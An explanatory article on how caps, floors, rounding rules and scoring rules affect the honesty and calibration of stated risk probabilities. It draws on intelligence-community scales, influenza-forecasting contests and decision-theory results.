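# How Caps, Floors and Rounding Rules Affect Honesty and Calibration in Risk Reporting

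## Caps, floors and rounding rules on stated probabilities

Many institutions limit the probabilities that staff may state when reporting a risk. Some set a minimum and a maximum, and others accept only a short list of values or phrases. These limits matter most for rare and serious events, because a person's estimate can easily fall outside the permitted values.

Suppose an analyst believes that an accident has a 0.01% chance of happening in the coming year, but the risk form accepts no number below 1%. If the form has room for words, the analyst can write "below 1%". This is a bounded report, which gives a range that includes the analyst's belief. Readers can tell that the analyst may have meant 0.5% or one in a million. If the form takes only a number, the analyst has to enter "1%", which is 100 times the believed probability. This is a substituted report, which presents the limit as the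 estimate, so readers have no reason to suspect that the analyst meant anything else.

Bounded and substituted reports differ in what the reader can see, so the same entry can change from one to the other. If a note on the form defines "1%" as "1% or less", the entry is a bounded report. It becomes a substituted report when somebody copies the figure into a summary without the note.

The 1% limit on this form is a floor, the lowest probability that a rule or form lets a reporter state. A cap is the highest, such as 99%. A rounding rule allows only certain values or categories, such as multiples of 10% or seven set phrases. Each of these limits leads to pooling, where people with different beliefs report the same value, so a reader cannot tell them apart. Under a 1% floor, someone who believes the probability is 0.9% and someone who believes it is 0.0001% both report 1%.

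The harm from pooling depends largely on the action thresholds, the probabilities at which a decision changes. Suppose a safety office orders an extra inspection whenever the risk of an accident is 0.1% or more. The analyst's estimate of 0.01% does not call for an inspection and a colleague's estimate of 0.5% does, but both write "below 1%", so the office has to inspect in both cases or in neither. If the office instead inspects only at 1% or more, "below 1%" is all the information it needs, but reporting either estimate as "1%" would trigger an inspection that neither analyst thinks necessary.

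### Honesty and calibration

Someone who objects to the entry "1%" may mean that it is dishonest, because the analyst does not believe it, or that it is poorly calibrated, because such accidents do not happen 1% of the time. An honest report states what the reporter believes, or openly states a range containing it. Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so events given 10% should happen about 10% of the time. The meteorologist A. H. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, made the same distinction for weather forecasts. He called the match between forecast and judgment "consistency" and the match between forecast and observation "quality", and distinguished both from "value", the benefit that decision makers get from using the forecast.

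Honesty in this sense depends on whether the report matches the belief, regardless of motive. An analyst who thinks a risk is below 1% but enters "1%" because the form accepts nothing lower may not wish to mislead anyone, but the report is still not honest in this sense. One can ask whether a single report is honest, but calibration requires many reports and their outcomes. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls it a "joint property" of the forecasts and the outcomes.

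A report can have either property without the other. Each row below covers 1,000 forecasts about separate accidents, and in every row the analyst believes that each accident has a 0.1% chance. (With a belief of 0.01%, a thousand cases would probably include no accident at all, and nobody could check the calibration.)

| The analyst states | Accidents in 1,000 cases | Honest? | Calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
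| 0.1% | 1 | yes | yes |
| 0.1% | 10 | yes | no |
| 1% | 10 | no | yes |
| 1% | 1 | no | no |
| below 1% | 1 | yes | yes, but only as a range |

If an analyst sincerely states a 0.1% risk of an accident in each of a thousand cases and ten accidents occur, the analyst underestimated the risk by a factor of ten. A 1% floor would have made the report perfectly calibrated but dishonest, since the analyst believed the risk was 0.1%. People who defend floors because the analysis might be wrong have this possibility in mind. But if the analyst was right, an office that adds up the thousand entries of "1%" will plan for ten accidents and see one.

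The report "below 1%" passes both tests, but it would also have passed the second if there had been no accidents or nine. Calibration alone is not hard to achieve. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a climatological forecast, which states the long-run record for a place and date regardless of current conditions. It is calibrated by construction, but it often lacks what they call sharpness, the concentration of a forecast on particular outcomes.

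A rounding rule can hide differences between risks and still leave the reports calibrated. Suppose an analyst correctly assigns a probability of 22% to each of 500 events and 38% to each of another 500, but must report 30% for all of them. About 110 events in the first group and 190 in the second will happen, or 300 in 1,000, so the reports are calibrated, but the reader can't tell the two groups apart. A floor raises every probability it changes, so its errors can't cancel out in this way.

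### How forecasters are graded

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, write S(P, Q) for the average penalty a forecaster expects when stating P and believing Q. The rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q, so that stating anything other than one's belief raises the expected penalty.

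Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. An analyst who states 1% for an accident that then happens gets (0.01 − 1)² = 0.9801, close to the worst possible score of 1. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened:

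Logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

For the same 1% forecast and the same accident, the logarithmic score is −ln(0.01), or about 4.61. Lower is better in both formulas. Some users drop the minus sign from the logarithmic score, which makes higher better but doesn't change the ranking of forecasters.

The two scores diverge near 0% and 100%. If the analyst had been free to state 0.01%, the accident would have produced a Brier score of 0.9998, hardly worse than before, and a logarithmic score of 9.21, twice as bad as before. At a stated 0%, the Brier score would have been 1 and the logarithmic score infinite. Forecasting sites that use the logarithmic score therefore have a practical reason to limit stated probabilities. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that the site restricts predictions on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which keeps the worst score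 on its main scale at −897 instead of minus infinity. It also warns users that the stakes are lopsided near these limits, since going from 99% to 99.9% improves the logarithmic score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if not.

Squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome rewards sincerity. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes an event has a 60% chance. If the forecaster states 60%, they expect a Brier score of 0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24. Stating 65% raises the expected score to 0.2425. The 0.0025 difference is the expected score loss, the amount a forecaster expects to lose by stating one probability while believing another.

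If the grader uses the plain gap instead of the squared gap, the sincere forecaster expects a gap of 0.48 and the one who exaggerates to 65% expects 0.47. Exaggerating improves the expected score, so the plain gap is an improper rule, although it looks just as sensible. All this assumes that forecasters may state any number, but the analyst who believes the risk is 0.01% must report at least 1% and cannot earn the score that an honest report would bring.

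### The seven steps of US intelligence

The best-known official scale is a rule for American intelligence analysts. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, laid it down in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), to give the directive its title, went through a further round of approval in June 2023. For any expression of likelihood, an analytic product "must use one of the following sets of terms":

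| One set of terms | The other set | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms, and those who mix the two sets must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. Analysts may also state their confidence in a judgment, meaning how well supported it is, but they must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

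This table rounds, caps and floors probabilities. The outermost steps are each 4 percentage points wide, while "unlikely" and "likely" each cover 25, so an analyst who believes 22% and one who believes 44% both write "unlikely". Neighbouring steps share a boundary, so 20% could be either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The table has no term for a probability below 1% or above 99%.

An analyst who believes an event has a 0.01% chance will presumably call it "remote". A reader who looks the word up will find that it means 1–5%, a range that does not contain the analyst's belief. "Remote" is therefore a substituted report in this case, even though it stands for a range. It is also hard to reconcile with another requirement in the same directive, that the message a customer receives "should be the one the analyst intended to send". The analyst could add that the chance is well below 1%, since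 the directive does not forbid this. One could also argue that questions about foreign governments seldom support a belief as precise as one in 10,000, so the missing steps would rarely be used.

ODNI added its percentages fairly late. The National Intelligence Council's *Iran* (2007), an estimate of that country's nuclear program, explained its vocabulary without numbers. "Unlikely" and "remote" meant a less than even chance and did not imply that the event would not occur. The estimate used "we cannot rule out" for an improbable event whose consequences made it worth mentioning. That phrase has no lower limit, so it is arguably the more honest choice for the analyst with the 0.01% belief, though it gives a reader very little information.

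The idea of tying probability words to odds goes back to the early Cold War. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent recalled a 1951 estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Kent, who sat on the board that issued it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack, but a senior State Department official had understood something much lower. When Kent asked the other board members what they had meant, their answers ran from 20% to 80%.

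Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, then drew up a chart of 11 phrases with odds attached. They soon gave it up because the distinctions were "unjustifiably sharp" for such inexact data, and no reader would recover them from the words. Their second chart had five steps, centered on 7%, 30%, 50%, 75% and 93%, each with a margin. Certainty and impossibility were outside the range in which analysts were to estimate. The lowest step had a margin of about 5 points and so reached down to 2%, which gave this chart a floor too. A belief of 15% fell in a gap between "almost certainly not" and "probably not".

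Kent never got the agencies to adopt the chart, and loose wording continued to cause misunderstandings. Friedman, Baker and colleagues give an example in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this as favorable.

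Analysts may not use even a binding scale in their daily writing. In *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a former US analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments reports that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, not a survey. The article proposes a coarser, four-step scale, arguing that analysts would actually use it.

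### The reasons for limits

Institutions and their defenders justify such rules in several ways.

- **False precision.** An exact figure suggests a rigor that the judgment behind it lacks; the National Intelligence Council explained in 2007, in a passage that Friedman and colleagues quote, that precise numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend".
- **Overconfidence.** People tend to attach too much certainty to their estimates, so a rule that keeps them away from extreme numbers might bring their reports closer to the truth, an argument that Friedman and colleagues set out although they themselves found that coarse scales cost accuracy.
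- **Comparability.** If everyone draws on the same few terms, a reader can set one agency's judgment beside another's, and ODNI calls consistency in the terms "critical to success in expressing uncertainty".
- **Alarm.** A specific number for a catastrophe, even a very small one, may frighten the public or a minister more than a phrase such as "very low" would.
- **Liability.** An organization that put a risk at 0.01% in writing may fear how the figure will look in court after the accident.

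ODNI does not give alarm or liability as a reason in ICD 203. It also instructs analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to minimize the risk of being wrong.

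## What scoring rule theory says about a restricted scale

Under any strictly proper score for a yes-or-no event, an analyst gets the best expected score by reporting their belief if the form accepts it, and otherwise the limit nearest to it. An analyst who believes a risk is 0.01% should therefore enter 1% if the form accepts nothing lower, and one who believes it is 5% should also enter 1% if the form accepts nothing higher.

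This is easy to check for the Brier score. An analyst who believes p and states x expects a penalty of p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x², which is the same as

p(1 − p) + (x − p)²

The first part depends only on the belief. The second is the squared distance between the report and the belief, so the analyst does best by reporting the permitted value closest to the belief.

For other scores the proof takes one more step. Predd and colleagues show that every proper score for a yes-or-no event comes from a strictly convex function φ, a curve that bends upward throughout. The penalty for stating x is −φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x), where y is again 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Averaging over the two outcomes and differentiating gives the rate at which the expected penalty changes as x rises:

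φ″(x) × (x − p)

If φ has a second derivative, as it does for the Brier and logarithmic scores, then φ″(x) is never negative because the curve bends upward. The expected penalty therefore falls as the report x rises towards the analyst's probability p, and increases once x passes p. If p lies outside the permitted range, the analyst should report the limit closest to it.

A floor forces the analyst to state a false number but gives no reason to move any further from the truth. It doesn't affect people whose beliefs lie within the permitted range, so a colleague who believes 3% still does best to state 3%. Readers who know about the floor can therefore take "3%" at face value. Only "1%" is ambiguous, because it can stand for any belief of 1% or lower.

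These results assume that people care only about maximizing their expected score. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, notes that proper scores typically fail to elicit accurate probabilities from risk-averse people. The results can also fail when the analyst has a stake in the decision that depends on the report.

A rounding rule leaves gaps between the permitted values, and the best choice between two neighboring values depends on the scoring rule. Suppose a form offers 1% and 10% but nothing in between, and an analyst believes the risk is 4.5%. Under the Brier score, the better answer switches from 1% to 10% at the midpoint, 5.5%, so the analyst should state 1%. Under the logarithmic score, it switches at about 4%, so the analyst should state 10%. If the form instead offers 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, an analyst who believes the risk is 1% should state 0% under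 the Brier score but 10% under the logarithmic score, because the logarithmic penalty for stating 0% is infinite if the event occurs.

*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012), following Lambert and Shoham, treats a form with a restricted scale as a multiple-choice question. Beliefs that share a best answer form a cell in a geometric partition called a power diagram. With only two outcomes, the cells are adjacent intervals. A rounding rule therefore pools neighboring beliefs, so if 22% and 38% lead to the same answer, every probability between them does too.

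### The expected score loss

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives a picture of what a misstatement costs. Plot the score that an honest forecaster expects, with higher scores better, against the forecaster's belief. The result is a convex curve. Draw the tangent to the curve at the stated probability x. The vertical gap between curve and tangent at the true belief p is the expected score loss, which mathematicians call a Bregman divergence. For the two common scores it works out as follows:

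Brier loss = (x − p)²

Logarithmic loss = p ln(p/x) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − x))

The second formula is the relative entropy between belief and report. The table shows the results of both formulas for the analyst with the 1% floor and for a colleague who believes the risk is 5% but whose manager refuses to sign any report that puts a risk above 1%.

| Belief | Rule | Report | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
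| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 1% floor | 1% | 0.000098 | 0.0095 |
| 5% | 1% cap | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |

Although the floor makes the analyst overstate the risk by a factor of 100 and the cap makes the colleague understate it by a factor of only five, the loss from the cap is about 16 times as large under the Brier score and four times as large under the logarithmic score. Even for someone who is certain that the accident will not happen, the loss from a 1% floor is no more than 0.0001 under the Brier score and 0.0101 under the logarithmic score. The loss from a 1% cap keeps growing as the believed probability rises, and at 50% it reaches 0.24 and 1.61 respectively.

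The losses caused by the floor are so small that they are hard to see in a track record. A thousand reports of "1%" from people who believe 0.01% add about 0.1 points to the total Brier penalty, while a single accident adds almost a full point.

If a rule sorts probabilities into bins of width w and the reporter states the middle of the bin, the rounding error lies between −w/2 and w/2. When beliefs are evenly spread, the average squared error, and so the average Brier loss from rounding, is w²/12. Rounding to the nearest 10% adds about 0.0008 on average, and halving the bin width cuts the loss to a quarter.

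The seven steps of the US intelligence directive have unequal widths. If beliefs are spread evenly between 1% and 99% and readers take the middle of each range, rounding adds an average loss of 0.0033, about twice as much as with seven equal steps. About 80% of that loss comes from the two 25-point steps, "unlikely" and "likely". For comparison, a forecaster who knew every true probability, evenly spread from 0% to 100%, would still have an average loss of 0.167 because the outcomes are uncertain. Real beliefs are not evenly spread, so measuring the loss from rounding in practice requires rescoring actual forecasts.

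### Losses counted by action threshold

A safety office can learn very little from a Brier loss of 0.000098 about whether the floor matters. *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989) connects scores to decisions through a method of comparing forecasters that covers both proper scores and simple choices between two actions.

Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, explains the connection through Alice, who has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Taking it costs her 1 unit if it rains and 2 if it stays dry. Leaving it costs her 4 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. She should take it if her probability of rain is above her action threshold of 2/5. One could grade a rain forecast by how much Alice loses by following it. A forecast of 41% would then get the same grade as one of 99%, since she takes the umbrella either way. This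 scoring rule is proper but not strictly proper.

Now suppose that many people will use the forecast, each with a different threshold c. Measure the stakes so that acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c. With this choice of units, acting is worthwhile exactly when the probability is above c. Let m(c) be the weight that the grader gives to decisions with threshold c. The total penalty for a stated probability x is then

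if the event happens: the integral of (1 − c) m(c) over all thresholds from x to 1

if it does not: the integral of c m(c) over all thresholds from 0 to x

If the event happens, people with thresholds above x lose because they did not act. If it does not happen, people with thresholds below x lose because they acted unnecessarily. Schervish proved that every such weighting gives a proper score and that, apart from some degenerate cases, every proper score arises this way. The score is strictly proper if the weight is positive almost everywhere. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, which is (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it does not. A weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) gives the logarithmic score, with corresponding values of −ln(x) and −ln(1 − x).

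The theorem also shows which decisions a limit makes worse. If an analyst believes p but states a higher number x, people with thresholds below p act and those with thresholds above x do not, as they would on an honest report. Only people with thresholds between p and x choose wrongly, and someone with threshold c expects to lose c − p. Integrating 2(c − p) over those thresholds gives (x − p)², the Brier loss again.

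For example, a firm faces a possible loss of $10 billion and can prevent it by buying a safeguard for $20 million. To minimize its expected cost, the firm should buy the safeguard when the probability of the loss is above 0.2%, because 0.2% of $10 billion is $20 million. Under a 1% floor, the lowest probability an analyst can report implies an expected loss of $100 million, so a firm that takes the report at face value always buys. If the analyst believes the probability is 0.01%, the expected loss is $1 million, and the firm has spent $19 million more than the protection is worth. If the analyst believes it is 0.5%, buying the safeguard is right, but the firm would have bought it whatever the analyst reported.

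A firm that knows about the floor can do a little better by using other evidence to estimate what people who write "1%" usually believe, but it must still buy the safeguard in all of those cases or in none. If the safeguard costs $200 million instead, the threshold is 2% and the floor does no harm, because neither a 1% risk nor a 0.01% risk justifies the purchase.

A cap can cost the firm more. Suppose the analyst believes the risk is 5%, the cap is 1% and the safeguard costs $300 million. The expected loss is $500 million, so the firm should buy the safeguard. But at the reported 1%, the expected loss is only $100 million, so the firm declines and gives up an expected $200 million. How often this happens depends on which safeguards are for sale, and the scores in the table above don't reflect that.

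*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves a related result about clipped forecasts. When a grader clips both forecasts and outcomes to the range from a to b, values below a become a and values above b become b. The difference between the Brier scores of the two clipped sets then measures the avoidable losses only of decisions with thresholds between a and b. The logarithmic score has the same property with its own weights. Clipping forecasts to between 1% and 99% is therefore harmless for decisions with thresholds in that range.

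The two scores give very different weight to small probabilities. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several people's forecasts, notes that the logarithmic score's weight grows without bound near 0 and 1. Thresholds between 0.1% and 1% together get about half as much weight as those between 1% and 50% under the logarithmic score, but less than a fiftieth as much under the Brier score. An office whose important decisions depend on risks below 1% would learn little about its floor from Brier scores. Neyman recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who needs forecasters to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones.

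For some users, even the logarithmic weights put too much emphasis on differences between very small probabilities. Levinstein considers the chance that his house will burn down within a year. The difference between 1% and 0.01% matters to him a lot, because at 1% he would pay far more for insurance, but the difference between one in a million and one in ten million hardly matters. A floor of one in a million would therefore be harmless to him, while a floor of 1% could lead to a badly overpriced policy.

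### Limiting the penalty instead of the report

Some graders let people state any number and limit the penalty instead. This looks like a similar precaution, but it rewards false reports.

Suppose a grader uses the logarithmic score but never charges more than −ln(0.01), or 4.61. An analyst who believes p and states 0% pays 4.61 if the accident happens and nothing if it does not, so the expected penalty is p ln(100). If p is at least 1%, an honest report has an expected penalty of −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Stating 0% is therefore cheaper whenever

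p ln(100p) < −(1 − p) ln(1 − p)

For small p the right-hand side is close to p, so the condition is roughly ln(100p) < 1, or p < e/100, which is about 2.72%. The exact threshold is 2.68%. If p is below 1%, an honest report gets the same maximum penalty as a report of 0% when the accident happens, and a slightly larger penalty when it does not. So anyone who thinks the probability of an accident is below about 2.7% gets the best expected score by reporting 0%.

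| Belief | Expected penalty for an honest report | Expected penalty for stating 0% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.028 | 0.023 |
| 1% | 0.056 | 0.046 |
| 2% | 0.098 | 0.092 |
| 3% | 0.135 | 0.138 |

The analyst who believes the risk is 0.5% would report "1%" under a 1% floor on the report, but "0%" under a limit on the penalty. A firm relying on the 0% report would not buy the $20 million safeguard, although it should at a risk of 0.5%.

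The order of two steps in a scoring program can determine whether analysts benefit from false zeros, which are forecasts of 0% for risks they believe are higher. A program that raises every forecast below 1% to 1% before taking the logarithm has the effect of a floor. An analyst who states 0% still receives a penalty of −ln(0.99) if the event doesn't happen, so stating 0% has no advantage over stating 1%. A program that takes the logarithm first and then caps large penalties encourages false zeros.

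*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to predict events, describes an optional logarithmic reward that treats any reported probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when the event happens. The paper proves that this reward is not proper, because a forecaster whose belief is below 0.1% gets a higher expected reward by reporting zero than by reporting that belief. By the calculation above, the same is true for beliefs up to about 0.27%. The Brier reward in the paper's experimental setup needs no such limit and is strictly proper.

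One reason graders limit penalties is that a single forecast of zero for something that then happens would otherwise give a contestant an infinitely bad average. FluSight, the influenza forecasting contest run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), therefore cut its logarithmic scores off at −10, as did *Adaptively stacking ensembles for influenza forecasting with incomplete data* (2019). Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) note in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* that this cut-off made the score improper. For a yes-or-no event, forecasters would gain by stating zero only if they believed the probability was below about 0.012%, so the effect is much weaker than when penalties are capped at 4.61.

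*LLM eBay* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a market for customized language models in which sellers describe a model's writing style and the platform tests the description. A quadratic score adjusts each seller's payment. Because the test is noisy, even a truthful seller can do badly, so a limit caps the loss. Without the limit, the best report for the score is the permitted one closest to the test result the seller expects. The limit makes this true only up to a bounded error.

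*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) models a set of questions, some of which are recorded with the wrong answer. Under an unlimited logarithmic score, a forecaster who stays within a range such as 1% to 99% can then beat one who states the true probabilities, because one mislabeled question can ruin a confident forecaster's average.

The score can also be seen as rewarding honest forecasts of what the record will show, rather than of whether an accident will happen. If 1% of recorded outcomes are wrong at random, an accident with a true probability of 0.01% has about a 1.01% chance of being recorded as having happened. A forecaster who states 1.01% is reporting that chance honestly, but readers who take it as the probability of the accident itself will overestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

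### The multibin score in influenza forecasting

FluSight also built a tolerance into its score. Teams forecast seven quantities, including the week the season would peak and the percentage of outpatient visits due to influenza-like symptoms one to four weeks ahead. For each quantity, they assigned probabilities to a list of possible values, such as bins 0.1 percentage points wide. The organizers did not want to punish near misses, so until the 2018/19 season they used a "multibin" logarithmic score. This was the logarithm of the total probability a team had given to the observed value and its neighbors, which were one week on either side for weeks and five bins on either side for percentages.

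The multibin logarithmic score was meant to measure "accuracy of practical significance". *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* (Bracher, 2019) shows with examples that it is improper. Suppose a team believes that the peak is equally likely to fall in week 3, 4 or 5. If it reports that belief, its expected penalty is 0.270 (dropping the minus sign, so that lower is better). If it instead claims to be certain of week 4, its penalty is zero whichever of the three weeks is correct, because the score also counts probability assigned to the weeks on either side of the actual peak.

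In another example, the team believes the peak has a 60% chance of coming in week 2 and only a 20% chance of coming in week 3. Its best forecast puts about 91% on week 3, 9% on week 5 and nothing on week 2. This lowers the expected penalty from 0.417 to 0.256.

The multibin score of a forecast equals, apart from a constant, the ordinary logarithmic score of a blurred version of that forecast, in which each value shares its probability equally with its neighbors. A team therefore does best when the blurred version matches its belief, which requires submitting a forecast sharper than that belief. Combining the bins into wider ones that don't overlap would have avoided this problem, because the ordinary logarithmic score would have been proper for them, but the detail within each wider bin would have been lost.

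Bracher also measured the effect on real forecasts, which a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory had submitted for the whole United States in the 2016/17 season. Adjusting them to exploit the score lowered the average penalty for all seven quantities, for example from 0.30 to 0.19 for the one-week-ahead forecasts and from 0.39 to 0.33 for the start of the season. Some of the adjusted forecasts had spikes of probability with gaps between them and would have been of little use to health officials. Bracher strongly doubts that any team gamed the score on purpose. But teams commonly tune their models to do well on the contest's measure, and this could have produced the same distortions without anyone noticing.

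### Scoring a range

A form with the category "below 1%" lets an analyst avoid a false point estimate, and a grader can score the answer without rewarding dishonesty. Levinstein shows that Schervish's construction also works with a short list of thresholds. An analyst whose belief lies between two neighboring thresholds expects the same penalty from every answer in that interval and a higher penalty from any answer outside it.

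With a single threshold at 1%, the grader gives a penalty of 0.99 for "below 1%" if the accident happens and 0.01 for "1% or more" if it does not. An analyst who believes the probability is p expects a penalty of 0.99p for the first answer and 0.01(1 − p) for the second. These are equal when p is 1%, so an analyst minimizes the expected penalty by answering "below 1%" when p is lower and "1% or more" when it is higher. A grader could score the US intelligence steps the same way, with thresholds at 5%, 20%, 45%, 55%, 80% and 95%.

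Ranges also work well for quantities that somebody will later observe. Bracher and colleagues recommend scoring an 80% interval, which should contain the outcome four times out of five, by its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome misses it. A forecast of 100 to 200 hospital admissions receives a penalty of 100 points if the outcome falls inside the range and 200 if it is 210. The score is proper, never becomes infinite for a finite miss, and needs no arbitrary cut-off. FluSight has since moved to this approach. In the three seasons from 2022 to 2025, teams submitted quantiles of weekly hospital admissions. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) evaluated these forecasts with a weighted combination of such interval scores.

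A quantile is the value below which a quantity falls with a given probability; the median is the 50% quantile. Kiefer describes a way to elicit quantiles that also works for people who dislike risk. Suppose a bank wants an expert's median estimate of the default rate on a new kind of loan. After the expert answers, the bank draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above the stated median, the expert wins a prize if the default rate turns out to be no higher than that number. Otherwise, a coin toss decides whether the expert wins the prize. Stating the true median always gives the expert whichever bet has the better chance of winning. Because there is only one prize, the expert's attitude to risk makes no difference.

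A range for the probability of a single event is harder to score, because nobody ever observes the probability. An analyst may honestly be able to say only that the risk lies between 0.01% and 1%. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, call such a belief imprecise and ask whether a score can reward people for stating the whole range. They call a score proper if the honest range does at least as well as any other report, whichever probability within the range one uses to calculate the expected score. The only fixed scores that meet this requirement give every report the same grade. Several earlier papers reached similar conclusions.

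Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the forecast's user, such as a firm. The firm announces a lottery over different ways of weighting the probabilities in the analyst's range. After the analyst reports, the firm draws one, acts on it, and pays the analyst a fixed fee plus a share of the result. Both ends of the range can then affect the payment, and honesty becomes the uniquely best policy. If the firm instead announced that it would always plan for the worst case, only the top of the range would affect its decision, and the analyst would have no incentive to state the bottom honestly.

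The proof requires a different best action for every probability, so a choice between buying and not buying a safeguard would not be enough. The payment is also awkward for catastrophes, because even a 0.001% share of a $10 billion loss would cost the analyst $100,000.

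## What happens when the stated number triggers a decision

A proper score rewards honesty only if the score is all the reporter cares about. Many reporters also have a stake in what the reader does next. An engineer who wants a product to launch gains from a low stated risk, and a safety team that wants a bigger budget gains from a high one. Reporters can also have unselfish motives. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that different forecasts of an Ebola outbreak may provoke different responses, so the most accurate forecast may not be the one that leads to the fewest deaths.

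*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) models a forecaster with a stake in the decision, using the example of a small town. The mayor plans a ceremony in the park but will rent a banquet hall if rain looks likely enough. The local weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if the mayor rents it. The forecaster's payoff is therefore the score for the forecast plus any kickback.

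Suppose the mayor rents the hall if the stated chance of rain is 40% or more, grades the forecast with the Brier score, and offers a kickback worth 0.01 Brier points. A forecaster who believes the chance is 32% expects to lose (0.40 − 0.32)² = 0.0064 points by stating 40%, but gains 0.01 from the kickback. A small lie loses few points under the Brier score but can still change the decision. Here, stating 40% gives the forecaster a net expected gain for any belief between 30% and 40%.

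The mayor can restore the incentive to be honest by canceling the forecaster's stake in the decision. Boutilier proves that a payment makes honesty optimal exactly when it equals a proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the decision. Here the mayor would use the Brier score as before and deduct 0.01 points whenever the town rents the hall. The forecaster doesn't need to know the 40% threshold in advance, only that the deduction will match the decision. A forecaster who expects to lose under this scheme may refuse to take part, so the mayor may have to add a fixed fee, unless the forecaster is an employee who has to answer.

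The mayor also has to know what the kickback is worth. If it is worth 0.0125 points but the mayor deducts only 0.01, the forecaster still has a stake of 0.0025 and will shift a forecast by up to 5 percentage points. Boutilier shows that if the mayor knows each of the forecaster's stakes to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying. The forecaster is most tempted to lie near the threshold, where the mayor is almost indifferent between the park and the hall, so the damage is limited. Keeping the threshold secret weakens the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who can guess the threshold well still gains on average.

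### Grades for the chosen option only

In Boutilier's model, the mayor's decision doesn't affect whether it rains, but many risk reports are about the consequences of the decision itself. If a company cancels a launch, nobody learns whether the launch would have caused an accident. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows that this can make experts lie even when they have no stake in the decision.

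Their example is a company that will invest in solar or wind energy, whichever seems more likely to make a profit. The current forecast gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind 2/5. The last expert to speak agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only 1/3. The company pays experts for improving the forecast, using a proper quadratic score, but can only grade the forecast for the investment it makes. If the expert reports both chances honestly, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast hasn't changed. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The company then makes the investment that the expert thinks is less likely to make a profit.

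Othman and Sandholm noticed this problem in 2010 and, according to Chen and colleagues, showed that no deterministic decision rule can give an expert a strict incentive to be honest about every option. Chen and colleagues prove that in a market with many experts, the company has to give every option some chance of being chosen. A suitable scoring rule then corrects for those chances, for example by dividing the score by the probability of the option taken. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will prepare evenly for all the questions if any of them might be graded and the less likely ones count for more.

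The chance of taking an unattractive option can be as small as the company likes, but it can't be zero. This is a serious obstacle when decisions are dangerous, because a safety office could hardly approve one in every thousand launches it considers reckless in order to grade the forecasts. Chen and colleagues suggest asking a single expert for a recommendation instead of probabilities, and they show how to reward the expert so that the expert does best by recommending what is best for the company. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes grading experts on related quantities that the company can observe whichever option it takes, so the company can always choose the option that looks best.

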